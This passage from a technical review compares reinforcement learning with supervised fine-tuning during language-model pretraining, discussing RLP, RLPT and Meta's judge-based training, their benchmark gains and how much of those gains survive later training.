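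The 18% comes from a favourable run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds produced runs that failed to improve, and the team reports the runs that worked. In one failed run, the reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%, which the model earned for format alone. Pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell. The reward on the training problems was nearly the same as in a successful run, so it did not reveal the failure. By 10 billion tokens the problem had disappeared.

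RL's advantage also shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. SFT on all 23 solutions beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and following this SFT with RL gave the best pass@1.

Direct RL was weaker on the harder MATH problems, where SFT followed by RL stayed ahead throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

- A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same text scored higher both before and after RL, but RL did not improve it by a larger amount.
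- Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain from RL much larger, and direct RL then matched SFT.

Adding the text also requires less compute than the other remedy, since it increases the training tokens by only a fifth. But more than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had trained on problems closely resembling those in the test. The result is stronger evidence for training on targeted data than for training on mathematical text in general.

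Sampling more answers during RL did not make up for insufficient training beforehand. In one test on problems that a fully pretrained model rarely solved, using 5 rollouts per problem led to similar final accuracy as using 64, with much less compute. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL raises scores faster after more pretraining, so starting RL very early has little benefit.

### Coverage and general skills

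Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In the usual order of SFT followed by RL, SFT raised pass@32 and RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the sharpening reported elsewhere comes largely from the SFT stage, because the model has seen solutions to the same questions before RL begins and has little left to discover.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. A rise in pass@32 can still come from sharpening, because 32 samples often miss answers that the original model would find within a few hundred. This happens on many problems when the checkpoint is weak. Yue and colleagues also found coverage losses in zero-RL models, which had no separate SFT stage, although the pretraining data for their Qwen base models may have included material similar to SFT data.

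SFT lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, whether the model trained on one solution per problem or all of them, while RL left the average almost unchanged. This fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers. However, the learning rate was 40 times as high for SFT as for RL, which could explain some of the drop.

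The team also combined the two methods by applying the average of an SFT update and an RL update at each step. This preserved general skills and gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among the methods that used one solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

None of these runs returned to text prediction after RL, so they show how early rewards can work, but not whether an early round of RL improves the finished model.

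### Rewarding thoughts that help predict text

Answer keys cover only a small part of what a model reads during pretraining. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, take the reward from the text instead. The model reads the beginning of a document and writes a thought about what comes next. The reward is

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context)

where x is the actual next token, p is the current model and p̄ is a slowly moving average of its past versions, which predicts without a thought. A thought earns a positive reward only if it makes the real next token more probable than p̄ does. After each update, p̄ moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. If it moved too quickly, the reward would shrink towards zero, and if it stayed fixed, the comparison would become too easy.

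The advantage of thought i in a group of G is

A_i = (G / (G − 1)) × (r_i − mean of all r)

Suppose p̄ gives the next token a probability of 0.2 and the model samples four thoughts.

| Probability after the thought | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.92 | +1.01 |
| 0.3 | +0.41 | +0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.1 | −0.69 | −1.13 |

This largely removes the problem of groups with no signal, because even when every thought in a group fails, their rewards usually differ. In an example from the paper, four equally likely thoughts have rewards of −0.8, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3. One update raises the probability of the least harmful thought from 25% to 29%. The paper argues that repeating this eventually leads to thoughts that help.

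*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises such methods for relying on "pseudo-rewards", because ordinary text has many valid continuations but the document contains only one. The objection is strongest when the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It applies less to RLP, which uses a logarithmic reward. That reward is highest on average when a thought leads the model to spread probability sensibly over several good continuations.

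RLP can reward a thought before every token, but the team used one random position per document and sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Long thoughts were essential. Training with the 2,048-token limit raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 34.0% to 42.2%, while training with a 64-token limit lowered it to 11.5%.

Generating thoughts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers compared RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary pretraining on 6 billion, which they estimate takes about as much compute. RLP averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining. RLP worked nearly as well on plain web pages as on curated reasoning data, averaging 42.1%. An earlier method, reinforcement pre-training (RPT), gives the model a reward of 1 if it predicts the next token correctly and 0 if it doesn't. With equal compute, RLP reached 46.0% in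 mathematics, while RPT reached 36.7%, barely above the 36.0% the model scored without either method.

RLP also raised the mathematics average of a partly trained 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 21.9% to 50.1%. The model had seen 4 trillion of its planned 20 trillion tokens. Some of the gain probably came from giving usable answers more often rather than from better reasoning. Before RLP, the model scored 11.6% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

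### Predicting whole sentences

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025) rewards a model for predicting the next sentence, or a missing sentence in the middle of a passage. The model reasons before writing its prediction. Another language model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise. An earlier version required a match with exactly one sentence, which worked poorly because one sentence may contain a single formula and the next a whole solution.

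The method, called RLPT, required SFT on instructions first so that the base models could attempt the task. Its training data included selected mathematics questions as well as web text. RLPT then raised Qwen3-4B's score on GPQA from 31.3% to 39.4% and on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2%. RLVR from the same starting point reached 27.6% on AIME 2024, so rewarding sentence prediction helped this model almost as much on that test as rewarding correct answers.

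In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used a judge's rewards to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch. The model learned to write the next 128 tokens of a document. At each step, the judge compared the model's attempt with a stronger model's rewrite of the original text, and the model trained on the winner. The rewrite usually won early in training, but the model's own text won more often later. The rewrites avoid the exploration problem by providing good text until the model can produce its own.

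A judge preferred the resulting model's text to that of an established model of the same size 32.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a model trained only on the original text. The resulting model scored 97.5% for safety, but ordinary training on the rewrites reached 96.7% without a judge. The judge did matter for quality. In a related experiment that continued training an existing model, the model began producing meaningless strings when it imitated its own text without a judge, and those strings scored 99.5% for safety. Han and colleagues want training to start from rewards alone, but the stronger model used here had already learned from human text.

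### How much survives later training

A gain during pretraining has little value if the usual SFT and RL would have produced it anyway. Three of the projects tested whether they would have. In their second method, Tan and colleagues had a large model insert thoughts into ordinary text, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the result, and then used RL to reward thoughts that led to a better continuation. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, over a comparison model without the reward stage.

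| Method, model and test | Lead before later training | Lead after later training |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics and science | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B, mathematics and science | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Rewarded thoughts, Llama 3 8B, five reasoning tests | 11.7 | 3.6 |

The first row corrects the averages in *RLP*, which divide the sum of five mathematics scores by six.

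Every RLP lead in the table shrinks by about half or more with later training, although the final scores are higher and Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe their gains as compounding. Later RL probably teaches some of the same habits as RLP, such as thinking before answering. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the remaining lead also depends on the sampling method. In science, RLP led 64.5% to 58.9% when the model always chose its most probable token, but trailed 64.8% to 66.9% with random sampling.

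The methods being compared also used different amounts of compute. The 12-billion-parameter baseline was trained on about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary text, while RLP used only 250 million, so more compute doesn't explain RLP's lead there. The smaller baseline in the first row used the same number of tokens as RLP but much less compute. RLPT followed by RLVR had one more stage of RL than RLVR alone, and a longer RLVR run might have closed part of the gap.

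In the Meta experiment, most of the benefit came from the teacher-written thoughts inserted into the text. After the same final RL, the model scored 16.5% if it had trained on the raw text, 34.8% with the thoughts, and 38.4% with both the thoughts and the rewards. The thoughts added about five times as many percentage points as the rewards did.

The gains tend to be smaller for stronger models. RLPT raised GPQA scores by 8.1 points for Qwen3-4B but by 2.0 for Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-8B's average on the five tests only from 59.0% to 59.5%, and fine-tuning on the inserted thoughts alone had lowered it to 42.9%. RLP did better with a larger model, raising Qwen3-14B-Base from 60.7% to 65.0%, but that comparison doesn't include later training. Qwen3-14B-Base is also the largest model in any of these experiments, and it is far smaller than the systems developers now release.

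Each RLP step took 2.25 times as long as an SFT step on the same hardware. Tan and colleagues accept that their approach is also slower, but expect it to be worthwhile when developers have more compute than new text to use it on. The best argument for these methods is therefore that they get more out of each document, which matters most when new text is scarce.
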